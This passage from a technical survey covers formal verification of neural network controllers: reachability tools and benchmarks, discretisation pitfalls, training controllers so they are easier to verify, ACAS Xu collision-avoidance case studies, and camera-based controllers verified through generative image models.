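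The other experiment compared splitting at any time step with splitting only the start set, allowing 96 subproblems for each. Splitting at any step reduced the final volume by a factor of 1.4 on the car and 1.7 on attitude control, but took 15 to 25 per cent longer. The average width fell by only 8 or 9 per cent on either problem.

CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of these benchmarks. Only seven of the 500 neurons in the car's controller were unstable in the first pass. Most of the looseness in the bounds came from the plant's equations, so the expected improvement from splitting a state was always larger. The results therefore support the new treatment of the plant, but they don't test the joint search over plant and network that motivated the design.

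A harder test used the image-based braking car from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, in which a generative network stands in for the camera. That study had divided the states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided for one controller. CLIPPER resolved 1,116 of them, in a set of experiments that took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Only 11 of these needed an analysis of the network. For the other 1,105, a simple argument about stopping distance was enough, because the car was so far from the obstacle, or so slow, that it would stop in time even if the network never braked.

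CLIPPER's two failures were the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft. No other tool solved them in discrete time either, although CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor in continuous time.

### Why discrete-time scores don't transfer

The discretisation follows the competition's own rule, known as forward Euler:

x(k + 1) = x(k) + f(x(k)) Δt

Euler discretisation assumes that the plant keeps moving at its present rate for the whole step. This is a good approximation for short steps, but some of the benchmarks use long ones. The TORA cart is attached to a wall by a spring. Without control or friction, the cart would oscillate with constant amplitude, but the Euler version multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + Δt²) at every step. With steps of 0.5 seconds, the amplitude triples over ten steps and the cart swings too far to reach its goal region, so two TORA specifications that tools have verified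 in continuous time fail after discretisation. The single pendulum's specification also fails, with steps of 0.05 seconds.

The same arithmetic raises a problem with the other TORA entry. Akinwande and colleagues describe it as an Euler map with one-second steps, in which the cart's position has to stay between −2 and 2. Under that map, every start in the given set leads to a position below −2.3 after three steps, whatever the controller does. Yet the results list CLIPPER, CORA and three other tools as having proved the specification. Those proofs can't apply to the system as described. The runs probably used a shorter step, which would affect all five tools alike.

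Even an accurate discretisation covers only the moments at which the steps end. Xie and Alanwar explain that, to extend a proof to the continuous plant, a tool must bound the scheme's error at every step and enclose the states between steps. Their scheme, a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, has an error per step that shrinks with the fifth power of the step length, compared with the square for Euler's method.

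Changing the problem can also change which tool looks best. CROWN-Reach settled 21 of 23 instances in the competition but solved only four of 12 in the discrete-time comparison by Akinwande and colleagues. It failed there on cruise control, which it verifies in three seconds in continuous time. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so they had to alter its source code, and they kept the settings its developers had chosen for continuous time. They checked every tool's settings against its competition scripts. They also reran CORA with settings tuned for each benchmark, which changed its volumes but not its verdicts.

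They attribute CORA's failures on the airplane and attitude control to its set representation, which takes more computation as the number of state variables and the size of the network grow. The cause is more likely something about the discretised problems or the settings, because in continuous time CORA verified attitude control in five seconds and the 12-variable quadrotor in 33.

### Ways to measure conservatism

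Whether a tool proves a specification is only a coarse measure of its conservatism. An enclosure that is 50 per cent too wide can still prove a specification with a generous margin, but on the docking problem even a 2 per cent excess causes the proof to fail. Researchers therefore also measure the size of the enclosures.

The most direct measure of conservatism is the volume of the computed set divided by the volume of the true set, but the true volume is hard to find. With three state variables, Lin and colleagues could use a Hamilton-Jacobi grid as the reference for NNV 2.0. For larger systems, researchers usually estimate the true set from many simulated runs. The end states of these runs all lie inside the true set, so the estimate is too small and the ratio overstates the conservatism. The overstatement tends to grow with the number of state variables, because random samples rarely land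 near the corners of a high-dimensional set.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) compares simulated runs with the ranges computed by DiffReach, a tool that combines Taylor models with CROWN on a graphics processor. The largest test is a simulated swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables in all. After 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, the computed ranges for the positions were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. DiffReach's computation took 0.2 seconds.

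This is a good result for so many variables, but the figure covers only positions. If all 72 ranges were 1.37 times too wide, the volume ratio would be about seven billion. Volume ratios are therefore comparable only between systems with the same number of variables, and the average excess in width is usually more informative.

The result also depends on the system. On a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, DiffReach's ranges for the position of the arm's tip were 1.8 and 2.0 times as wide as the sampled ranges. Splitting the start set into 512 pieces reduced the ratios to 1.5 and 1.4.

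A method that fails on its hardest cases can have a better average volume or volume ratio than one that completes them with loose bounds, because the failed runs are left out. In DiffReach's comparison with immrax on a single quadrotor, up to 95 per cent of immrax's sets had infinite volume because of numerical overflow, and its average volume covers only the remaining runs. DiffReach also produced infinite sets over long horizons. At five times the original horizon, its median volume ratio for a quadrotor with a neural controller was 18.6, or 6.2 when the ranges of three angles were split. These medians exclude the runs whose sets became infinite, which made up 42 per cent without splitting and 24 per cent with it.

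Another measure, which doesn't require knowing the true set, is the widest start set from which a tool can still prove the specification. Xie and Alanwar find it by trying a width, then widening it after each success and narrowing it after each failure until they locate the limit. Engineers can use the result to see which starting conditions the proof covers. The measure also correctly counts infinite sets as failures.

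The reduced start sets in the competition are rough measurements of this kind. CORA's proof for CartPole covers 40 per cent of each range. JuliaReach's proofs cover 1 per cent of each range for the quadrotor and half of each velocity range for docking. These figures are lower limits, because neither team claims its set is the largest possible. A set's width depends on the specification's margin as well as the tool's accuracy, so widths can't be compared across benchmarks.

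The number of pieces a proof uses is hard to interpret. For TORA's ReLU controller, JuliaReach used 240 pieces and CROWN-Reach used 12, which suggests that JuliaReach's enclosures are looser on this problem. But teams choose these numbers by hand, and fewer pieces might have been enough. The work per piece also varies. JuliaReach took about a quarter of a second per piece on TORA and more than 11 seconds per piece on the double pendulum. Computing time is also hard to interpret because it depends on the programming language and on how well the tool uses the hardware.

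### What a small benchmark set can show

Shared benchmarks let people compare tools on problems that the tools' developers didn't pick. They also help check soundness, because if one tool verifies an instance that another falsifies, at least one of them has an error. No such contradiction occurred in 2026 among CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, which use different set representations and largely separate code. Agreement is weaker evidence than a contradiction, because the tools could share a mistake or all be right by luck on an easy instance.

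The entries in one row don't always refer to exactly the same problem. The unicycle benchmark includes a small disturbance, which JuliaReach treats as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover a disturbance that changes during the run. In the written description of TORA, the outputs of two controllers are multiplied by 11. In 2024 the CROWN-Reach team noted that the competition used a different formula for one of the controllers, and the 2026 description still has the old formula. The organisers distribute the specifications as plain text and would like a standard machine-readable format.

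The benchmarks are also small. According to Sasaki and colleagues, no controller has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the largest has 12 inputs and six outputs. Verifiers can handle far larger networks in isolation, but the competition provides little evidence of how well closed-loop proofs would work with them. Experience with CLIPPER suggests that the present controllers are too small to be the main source of looseness in the bounds. The organisers call for larger networks, richer plants and harder specifications.

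The published times also leave out the work of finding good settings. The CORA team tuned its tool's parameters for every benchmark in 2026, and the JuliaReach team lists a different tolerance or split for most of them. After three years with the same 12 problems, a team can know in advance which variables to split and how finely, which an engineer with a new controller doesn't know. In 2024 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed a round in which teams would face unseen benchmarks and could not tune their tools, but the 2026 exercise had no such round.

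## Training controllers that are easier to verify

Engineers can tighten a loose bound with a better tool or finer settings. They can also change the controller, because two networks that compute the same command may not be equally easy to bound. Suppose the plant is again x′ = x + u, with x between −1 and 1. Both of these networks compute exactly u = −0.5x over that range:

- A: u = 0.5 − 0.5 ReLU(x + 1)
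- B: u = 0.5 ReLU(−x) − 0.5 ReLU(x)

In network A the ReLU is always on, so linear bounds are exact and the computed range of states halves at every step, as the true range does. In network B both ReLUs are unstable, and linear bounds only show that u is within 0.25 of −0.5x. If a tool keeps only the range of x after each step, that range shrinks by a quarter per step instead of a half, and after ten steps it is 58 times as wide as the true range. Splitting the range at zero would make the bounds on B exact too, but it would take more computation.

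A controller is also hard to verify if its command changes sharply between neighbouring states. Even exact bounds then give a wide set of commands, which enlarges the next set of reachable states.

### Two controllers for one robot

The 2026 competition includes a benchmark designed to measure how training affects verification. A simulated robot starts at rest within 0.1 of the point (3, 3) in each coordinate and has to be near the origin six seconds later, after 30 commands. A square obstacle lies directly between the start and the origin. Sasaki and colleagues describe two controllers for this task, both with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with set-based training, which updates the weights using whole sets of states instead of single ones.

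| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified, 412 s | verified, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified, 135 s (640 pieces) | verified, 22 s (25 pieces) |
| JuliaReach | not verified | verified, 7.6 s |
| immrax, continuous feedback | no result | verified, 33 s (225 pieces) |

CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that both controllers avoid the obstacle and reach the goal, so the ordinary controller is also safe but harder to verify. CORA could prove this only by splitting the start set recursively. CROWN-Reach needed 26 times as many pieces for the ordinary controller but only six times as long, probably because it analyses pieces in parallel and the other controller's 25 pieces are too few to use every core of a 64-core server.

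The comparison has only one network of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training. The competition's other pair, two controllers for a double pendulum, doesn't rule this out, because they must stay within different limits and have different control periods. The one labelled "more robust" violates its specification.

### How set-based training works

The method began with classifiers. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, start from the observation that larger sets make most verification methods more conservative. A network with small output sets should therefore be both more robust and easier to verify. Each training step has three parts:

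1. Surround the training input with a small set of possible inputs, and propagate that set through the network as a zonotope.
2. Compute a loss that combines the error at the centre of the output set with a penalty on the set's size.
3. Propagate the gradients of this loss back through the network and update the weights.

Earlier training methods also propagated sets, but they used them only to bound the worst output and then trained on a single gradient. Koller and colleagues compute a different gradient for each point of the output set, so one update can move the centre towards its target and pull the other points towards the centre.

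Suppose the output set has centre 2 and generators 0.3 and −0.1. Its width is 2 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8, so it runs from 1.6 to 2.4. In the reinforcement-learning version of the method, the penalty is proportional to the logarithm of the width, so halving the width reduces the penalty by the same amount whether the set is wide or narrow. The penalty's gradient pushes both generators towards zero equally. On its own, the penalty would favour a network that gives the same output for every input, so training has to balance it against accuracy.

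Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to controllers. They trained two networks together, an actor, which is the controller, and a critic, which estimates the total future reward of a command. At each step they put a box around the observed state, extending 0.1 in every variable, and propagate it through the actor to get a set of commands. The simulated system executes the command at the centre. The actor's weights are then updated to raise the critic's estimate for the central command and to narrow the set of commands. A variant that needs more computation also propagates the set through the critic and penalises the width of the resulting set of reward estimates.

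### What set-based reinforcement learning achieved

Wendl and colleagues evaluated their agents by a guaranteed minimum reward. They computed the reachable sets with CORA, took the worst state in each set, which in their tasks is the one farthest from the goal, and added up the rewards. They tested four systems with two to six state variables and trained each kind of agent five times. The set-based agents could be verified with errors in the observed state up to nine times as large as the other agents could.

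Several of the other agents had trained against adversarial attacks, in which an algorithm looks for the most damaging error in the observed state. These agents coped better with the attack they had trained on, but their guaranteed reward was no better than that of ordinary agents, so the training did not make them easier to verify. This doesn't prove that they are fragile, because a guaranteed minimum can be low either when the agent performs badly in the worst case or when the bounds are loose.

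Wendl and colleagues also ran four tools on a navigation task. Their times for CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach are close to those in the competition, so the networks are probably the same or closely related, and the two sets of results shouldn't count as independent evidence. The fourth tool, NNV, verified the set-based agent in 32 minutes but could not verify the ordinary one.

A large gain with CORA is unsurprising, because Koller, Ladner and Althoff also develop CORA, and both the tool and their training method rely on zonotopes. CROWN-Reach comes from another group and bounds the network with linear functions. The gain with it was only about sixfold, compared with 180-fold with CORA, but it shows that the benefit isn't specific to one tool.

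This training reduces performance somewhat when observations are accurate. On a quadrotor that moves only vertically, the agent with the narrowest command sets flew more slowly and reached its goal later than the others. A heavier penalty slightly lowered the guaranteed reward when observations had no errors and raised it when errors were large, but a very heavy penalty slowed training or stopped it from converging. The variant that needs more computation recovered some of the lost performance.

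Training also takes longer. Wendl and colleagues timed both variants on three tasks, where the faster one took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as ordinary training and the slower one took four to five times as long. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with more complicated dynamics, even the faster variant took 7.7 times as long.

### Controllers that act on cells

Instead of making the network's output easier to bound, it is possible to avoid bounding it at all. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, motivate this with a plant that has two state variables:

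ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁³,  ẋ₂ = u

Both variables start between 0.7 and 0.9, and an ordinary network chooses u. Tian and colleagues analysed this loop with POLAR. From the third step to the fourth, the error interval in POLAR's Taylor model of the network grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47, while the error interval for the plant grew from ±0.17 to ±0.46. Most of the new error therefore came from the network, although the growing set of states increased both errors.

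Their remedy is to divide the state space into a grid of cells before training and to add a layer at the front of the network that replaces each state with the bounds of its cell. With cells 0.1 wide, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes the four numbers 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. Every other state in that cell produces the same four numbers, so the network gives the same command throughout the cell. Standard training algorithms work unmodified because the new layer has fixed weights.

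To compute the next reachable set, the tool BBReach cuts the current set along the cell boundaries. For example, it cuts a box with x₁ from 0.15 to 0.25 and x₂ from 0.15 to 0.3 into four pieces. It runs the network once for each piece, and the result is exact for every state in that piece. With an ordinary network, the output for one state would prove nothing about the other states in its piece. Because the command is constant within each piece, BBReach then only has to bound the plant's motion. Finally, it merges nearby pieces into larger boxes, which adds some unreachable states but keeps the number of pieces manageable.

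Tian and colleagues tested this on seven tasks with two to six state variables, using four networks for each task. BBReach verified all 28 instances. POLAR verified 24, and the four it failed on all had networks with 100 neurons per layer. Verisig 2.0 verified 11 of the 14 instances with tanh networks and doesn't support the other 14, which use ReLUs. On the TORA cart, Verisig 2.0's bound on the command had reached 10⁷ by the time the tool stopped, while the states in simulated runs grew about linearly.

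BBReach's computing time hardly depends on the size of the network. For a cruise controller with six state variables, it took about 15 seconds on one core both for a network with three layers of 20 neurons and for one with four layers of 100. POLAR took 84 seconds for the smaller network and 677 for the larger. But BBReach analysed networks trained on cells, while the other tools analysed ordinary networks of the same shape, so the results reflect differences in how the controllers were built as well as how they were verified.

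On these problems, the networks with cells earned about as much reward as ordinary ones over five training runs per task. Training them took 7 to 81 per cent longer, but never more than eight seconds longer.

Cell size is difficult to choose. The command is constant inside a cell and can jump at its edge, so smaller cells allow finer control but create more pieces to analyse. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the number of reachable states can grow exponentially in the worst case, and suggest using larger cells with a linear rule in each.

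### Penalising the whole reachable tube

Set-based training penalises the size of the command set that a single pass through the network produces, but the size of the reachable tube also depends on the plant. Training can penalise the tube's size directly if the reachability tool is differentiable, meaning that it can calculate how a small change in each weight would change that size. Sasaki and colleagues note that immrax supports this kind of training.

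DiffReach is a more recent example, from May 2026. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, Shen and Chou train controllers to imitate recorded commands and add a penalty based on

ln(1 + V)

where V is the sum of the widths of the computed sets, over all state variables and all time steps. At the start of training these sets can be so large that the penalty gives little useful guidance. Shen and Chou therefore begin with a horizon of one step and lengthen it gradually. They apply the same penalty to networks that predict how a system moves.

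Shen and Chou tested the penalty on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, with 1,000 random start sets. Training with it made the computed sets much smaller and closer to the range of simulated runs, but the networks became slightly worse at prediction or tracking. When used in a planner, the networks helped mainly under large disturbances, where a planner with ordinary networks and no reachability constraints failed much more often. A physical robot arm also pushed the block successfully while replanning about ten times a second, but this was a demonstration, not a measured comparison.

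The smaller sets don't guarantee tight bounds over longer runs. Over the original horizon, the quadrotor controller's computed sets had a median volume 1.9 times that of the sampled ones, but at five times that horizon many became infinite. DiffReach's test on a swarm with 72 state variables didn't use this kind of training.

### Larger networks and richer tasks

Wendl and colleagues' actors have two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 neurons, and Tian and colleagues' largest networks have four layers of 200 neurons. The proofs in both studies involve at most six state variables, and most of the tasks are to reach or hold a target. None of the controllers takes camera images as input. Training on cells would be particularly hard to extend to images, because each pixel would add an axis to the grid.

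Wendl and colleagues trained a set-based agent for Hopper but could not verify it, because they know of no tool that computes reachable sets for such a system. Instead, they tested the agent in 200 runs under random errors and 50 under an adversarial attack. Its worst results were better than those of the other agents. This is evidence that the agent is more robust, but not that it would be easier to verify.

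It is also unclear how much retraining would help when the plant causes most of the looseness in the bounds. For the unicycle car, where CLIPPER found few unstable neurons, using a network that is easier to bound would remove little of the error. A controller that draws neighbouring states together could still help, because smaller sets also tighten the bounds on the plant. The unsolved docking and CartPole benchmarks would be good tests, but none of these studies retrained a controller for either.

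## Case studies of individual controllers

Most of the controllers in the competitions and training experiments were built as test cases for verification. In aircraft collision avoidance, however, engineers wanted neural networks because the decision table that the networks replace is too big for an aircraft's computer.

### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS X is a family of systems that tell pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers divide encounters into discrete states and use dynamic programming to score every possible advisory in each state. The scores balance collision risk against unnecessary alerts, and the pilot receives the advisory with the highest score. The table of scores grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but a set of neural networks can approximate it in about a thousandth of the space.

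ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system, has five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The early prototype that Reluplex analysed has 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network's five inputs are the distance between the aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. The control loop can switch networks every second.

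Reluplex proved open-loop properties, for example that a network commands a turn when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. These properties don't establish that the turn prevents a collision. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) came closer by working out where each advisory is safe and using Reluplex to look for unsafe advisories. It found thousands of them in networks trained on a similar, simplified system.

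### Forward proofs for two simplified systems

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) analysed the whole control loop. Because parts of ACAS X were not public, they built two open-source systems modelled on early versions of it. VerticalCAS gives the pilot instructions to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS gives instructions to turn. The failure set consists of near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

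The method divides the state space into cells. For each cell, a network verifier finds every advisory the network could give anywhere in it. The equations of motion then give a box of states the aircraft could be in one second later, and every cell that this box overlaps counts as reachable. The process repeats until it reaches a collision or the set of reachable cells stops changing. The second outcome proves safety for all time.

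Verifying VerticalCAS took 653,600 cells and 5.5 hours of processor time. The proof guarantees at least 390 feet of vertical separation when the aircraft lose horizontal separation. It assumes that the other aircraft flies level and that the pilot's acceleration matches a fixed value for each advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer then let the acceleration deviate from that value by increasing amounts. With a deviation of 5 ft/s², the smallest separation was 101 feet, just enough for the proof to succeed. With 6 ft/s², the proof failed.

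With a tolerance of 5 ft/s², the proof covers every acceleration that the system's designers expected from a pilot following a climb or descent advisory. For a pilot told "clear of conflict", the designers expected accelerations of up to 10.7 ft/s² in either direction, but the proof covers only those up to 8 ft/s².

Pilots who took up to three seconds to react were a bigger problem. The network could advise a descent, then reverse its advisory because the aircraft was still climbing on older advice, and do this repeatedly. The computed reachable set then included many collision states. After Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule against more than one reversal, the proof succeeded again.

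Verifying the collision avoidance system HorizontalCAS took 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, even with speeds fixed at 200 ft/s for the aircraft carrying the system and 185 ft/s for the other. The proof guaranteed 1,046 feet of separation. The method could not prove safety when the turn rates were relaxed slightly, when the two speeds were equal, or when position measurements could be wrong by 5 per cent. These failures do not show that the system is unsafe, because the method over-approximates both the network and the motion.

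### Backward from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the original 45 networks by searching backward from the collision states. They assumed perfect sensors, constant speeds, a pilot who obeys at once, and another aircraft that only flies straight, all of which favour the system.

Suppose the aircraft are in a collision state after one second of a strong left turn. For a fixed turn rate the equations of motion are linear and reversible, so Bak and Tran can compute the exact set of possible states one second earlier. They then discard the states where the network would have given a different advisory, which they identify by rounding each state to a grid and running the network on the grid points. They repeat this process until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, a distance at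 which the system is not yet active. In the second case, they have found a path from a legitimate start to a collision.

The search is exact for a system that rounds its inputs, and it works for networks of any size because it only has to run them. The original networks don't round, so Bak and Tran replay each collision on them. If the replay is safe, they make the grid finer and search again.

Bak and Tran divided the collision states into about 1.27 million pieces. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replays confirmed collisions in the original system. In one, the drone is already moving away from the other aircraft's path when the system turns it back. In another, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the other aircraft jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that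 this jump in the input causes the failure.

Many of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, out of a full range of 100 to 1,200, and proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes. At 964 ft/s they found another collision in the original system. The safety proof covers only the rounded system, but the collisions occur with the original networks.

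At the fixed speeds used for HorizontalCAS, the backward search proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors. This is about two hours of processor time, compared with 227 hours for the forward method. But the forward proof covers HorizontalCAS without rounding.

### The VerticalCAS benchmark

The annual competition includes a small VerticalCAS problem, and every tool that attempts it settles it in under a second. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the aircraft carrying VerticalCAS is descending towards it at one of four speeds. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for the next ten seconds. The specification covers every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools fix one rule for choosing it. The "worst" rule always picks the acceleration that brings the two aircraft closer together, and the "middle" rule picks the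 central value.

Sasaki and colleagues report the verdicts in the table. The last column adds the smallest gap reached from the closest starting point if the pilot immediately climbs as hard as the benchmark allows.

| Initial descent (ft/s) | Middle response | Worst response | Gap with the strongest climb (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved | 111.5 |
| 22.5 | proved | refuted | 105.5 |
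| 25.5 | refuted | refuted | 99.5 |
| 28.5 | refuted | refuted | 91.8 |

With the worst response, the tools proved safety for one descent speed and refuted it for three. At the two highest speeds, no controller could meet the specification, because even the strongest climb comes too late. Only the case at 22.5 ft/s is evidence about the network's choice of advisory.

None of the refuted cases is a near mid-air collision either. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation, so they are still well apart when the ten seconds end. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the safety of VerticalCAS.

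### Proving that a controller never reaches its goal

Sound arithmetic can also prove that a controller fails. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) looked for trajectories that stay away from the goal in two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. They compared large neural networks with small ones and with short formulas, which engineers often prefer because people can read them.

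A simulation can't establish that a pendulum will swing forever, because it has to stop at some point and rounding errors build up until then. Cyranka and colleagues instead prove that the trajectory is a closed loop. A loop of *m* states satisfies *m* equations, each requiring one state to be the successor of the one before. Written together, these equations are G(X) = 0, where X lists all the states. A numerical search gives an approximate solution, and the proof then studies the map

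T(X) = X − A·G(X)

where A is approximately the inverse of G's derivative. If T maps a small ball around the approximate solution into itself and always brings points in the ball closer together, the ball contains exactly one solution. Interval arithmetic bounds every rounding error in these checks.

On the pendulum, a formula from an earlier paper looked as good as the large network until Cyranka and colleagues changed the simulator. The table gives average returns over 100 runs, where zero is the best possible:

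| Controller | Simulator used in training | Explicit Euler, same time step |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | −150 | −703 |
| Network with 10 neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Large network | −149 | −138 |

They proved that the formula can keep the pendulum swinging endlessly under explicit Euler. With shorter time steps, from 0.01 down to 0.001 seconds, they proved this for both integration schemes. The theorems apply to simulators that move in discrete steps, but the same behaviour at ever shorter steps suggests that a continuously moving pendulum would also swing endlessly, and that the coarse training simulator hid the problem. One of their own formulas can cause endless swinging even in the simulator used to train it.

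The large networks did better. On the pendulum, the search found no stable loops for the large network, though it found some unusually bad runs. On the cart, Cyranka and colleagues proved that loops exist, but only as small oscillations close to the upright position. A search at half the usual time step found a much worse run, but they could not bound its penalty rigorously because the wrapping effect over so many steps, in a network with layers of 400 and 300 neurons, made the intervals too wide. Wrapping affects the loop proofs less because they enclose all the states at once.

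### Replacing a camera with a network

A controller that steers by camera adds a difficulty absent from these cases, because no equation gives the image the camera will record in a given state. Lin and colleagues avoided the problem in their taxiing and rover studies by assuming bounds on the perception error. Another approach is to train a network to generate the images and include it in the control loop. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), researchers use such generators because no established method describes the full range of real images mathematically.

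Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a neural network that controls a taxiing aircraft from images. Each image has 8 × 16 pixels, so the controller takes 128 numbers as input. They used a second network, the generator, to produce these images from only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two latent variables that account for differences between images taken in the same state. Connecting the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs, which existing verifiers can handle.

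The generator was trained on 10,000 flight simulator images as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network tries to tell the generator's images from the simulator's. Most verifiers could not handle this generator, so a simpler ReLU network was trained to copy it.

A verifier bounded the steering angle for each of 16,384 cells, over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values. The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway, but was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point away from the centre. The reachable set from all starting positions on the runway, with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the centreline and stayed there.

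The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image is from the closest generated one. This check can show when a generator leaves out part of the runway markings, as one of theirs did, but it can't detect conditions missing from the training images, which came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway. Katz and colleagues also chose the latent range, cutting it from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator drew odd artefacts near the ends. They report that this hardly affected the distances.

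### The braking car with a camera

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* reduced the over-approximation in this approach in two ways. Composition bounds the plant, generator and controller as one function, and unrolling bounds several control steps at once, as symbolic analysis does. The paper tested them on the image-based braking car that CLIPPER also analysed, at distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 m/s. The car uses 32 × 32 pixel greyscale images and receives 20 commands a second.

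In September 2026 Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all 10,000 cells of this problem by combining random search for failures with forward and backward analysis:

| Images and method | Verified | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, composition and unrolling | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
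| Greyscale, combined method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, combined method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The earlier method left 3,868 cells undecided, and 3,867 of them turned out to be safe, so its "unknown" verdicts came almost entirely from loose bounds.

As CLIPPER's results suggested, the safety of many cells depends little on the camera. Even with no braking command, the car in this model slows at 2.53 m/s², which is enough to keep it safe in roughly 3,770 cells. Backward analysis verified almost the same number, 3,774, including all 2,669 that the earlier method had verified. The earlier proofs probably covered only cells where the car needs no braking command. About 3,300 of the unsafe cells contain states from which even full braking comes too late. The network's behaviour decides the outcome in only about 2,900 cells, and the new method proved 2,762 of them safe.

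The complete greyscale result depends on a generator that produces inaccurate images. They scored 0.449 against images outside its training set on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Akinwande and colleagues built a smaller image generator whose latent variables stand for physical conditions such as lighting, and it scored 0.713. The last row of the table uses a colour version, which scored 0.823. Of the undecided cells in that row, they had analysed only three.

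To make the colour problem manageable, they also replaced the part of the controller that estimates distance from the image. The replacement has an average error of 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the original. In 10 GPU-hours they could verify 120 cells with the replacement but only 10 with the original.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) criticises GANs for a different reason, which is that their latent variables are meant to make images diverse, whereas verification needs a small set of physically plausible images. Generating only one image per state gives tighter bounds, but then the proof doesn't cover changes in light or weather. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces, and all their images come from a driving simulator.

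### What aviation certifiers ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration have both published initial guidance on certifying machine learning. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) explains that EASA wants, among other things, a measurable bound on how well a network generalises and verification against a formal specification. Testing on samples is not enough. EASA also acknowledges in its guidance that the bounds from statistical learning theory are usually too loose for large networks.

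Christensen and colleagues propose to meet these requirements without reachability analysis. They run the collision-avoidance networks on every entry of the original decision table and store the entries the networks get wrong in a smaller table, the safety net. In operation, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there. For HorizontalCAS, the networks were right on 99.65 per cent of the entries, and the whole system takes up 4.8 megabytes. For VerticalCAS, they were right on 97.8 per cent, and the system takes up 223 megabytes.

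The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point and rounds any state in between to the nearest grid point. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several of EASA's objectives by construction, but this is their reading of the guidance, not a ruling by the agency. Matching the original table also does not establish whether that table prevents collisions. Reachability analysis could help determine this, and Bak and Tran suggest that their backward search might suit certification because a controller that rounds its inputs behaves like a large lookup table.

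A full-scale system would be much harder to build this way. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one part of the ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion entries, compared with 53,792 in their HorizontalCAS version.

### How often controllers fail

Bak and Tran also estimated how often random simulation would find the failures in ACAS Xu. With both aircraft at the same altitude, they found about one collision in every 88,000 simulated encounters. When the aircraft were also approaching each other vertically, the rate was about one in 21 million. In 150 million of these simulations, no collision involved a drone flying faster than 343 ft/s, although the backward search had found one at 964 ft/s.

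These rates are for uniformly drawn encounters, not for real air traffic. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) addresses frequency more directly by using a stochastic model of how the aircraft move to derive a probabilistic guarantee for networks like those in VerticalCAS. The guarantee depends on that model as well as the equations of motion.

A single case can show that a proof is possible or that a flaw exists, but not how common either is among learned controllers. None of these studies used randomly chosen controllers. Cyranka and colleagues searched for the worst trajectories they could find, and the ACAS studies covered a few closely related designs.

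## Learned world models and general AI systems

When a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets, the result depends on how the bag folds and how the sweets slide inside it. Nobody has usable equations for this, and the robot's cameras can't see into the bag. The camera studies of cars and aircraft used learned image generators, but they used known equations for how the vehicles moved. For the bag, researchers have to learn a model of the motion itself from recordings.

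### A safety filter learned from images

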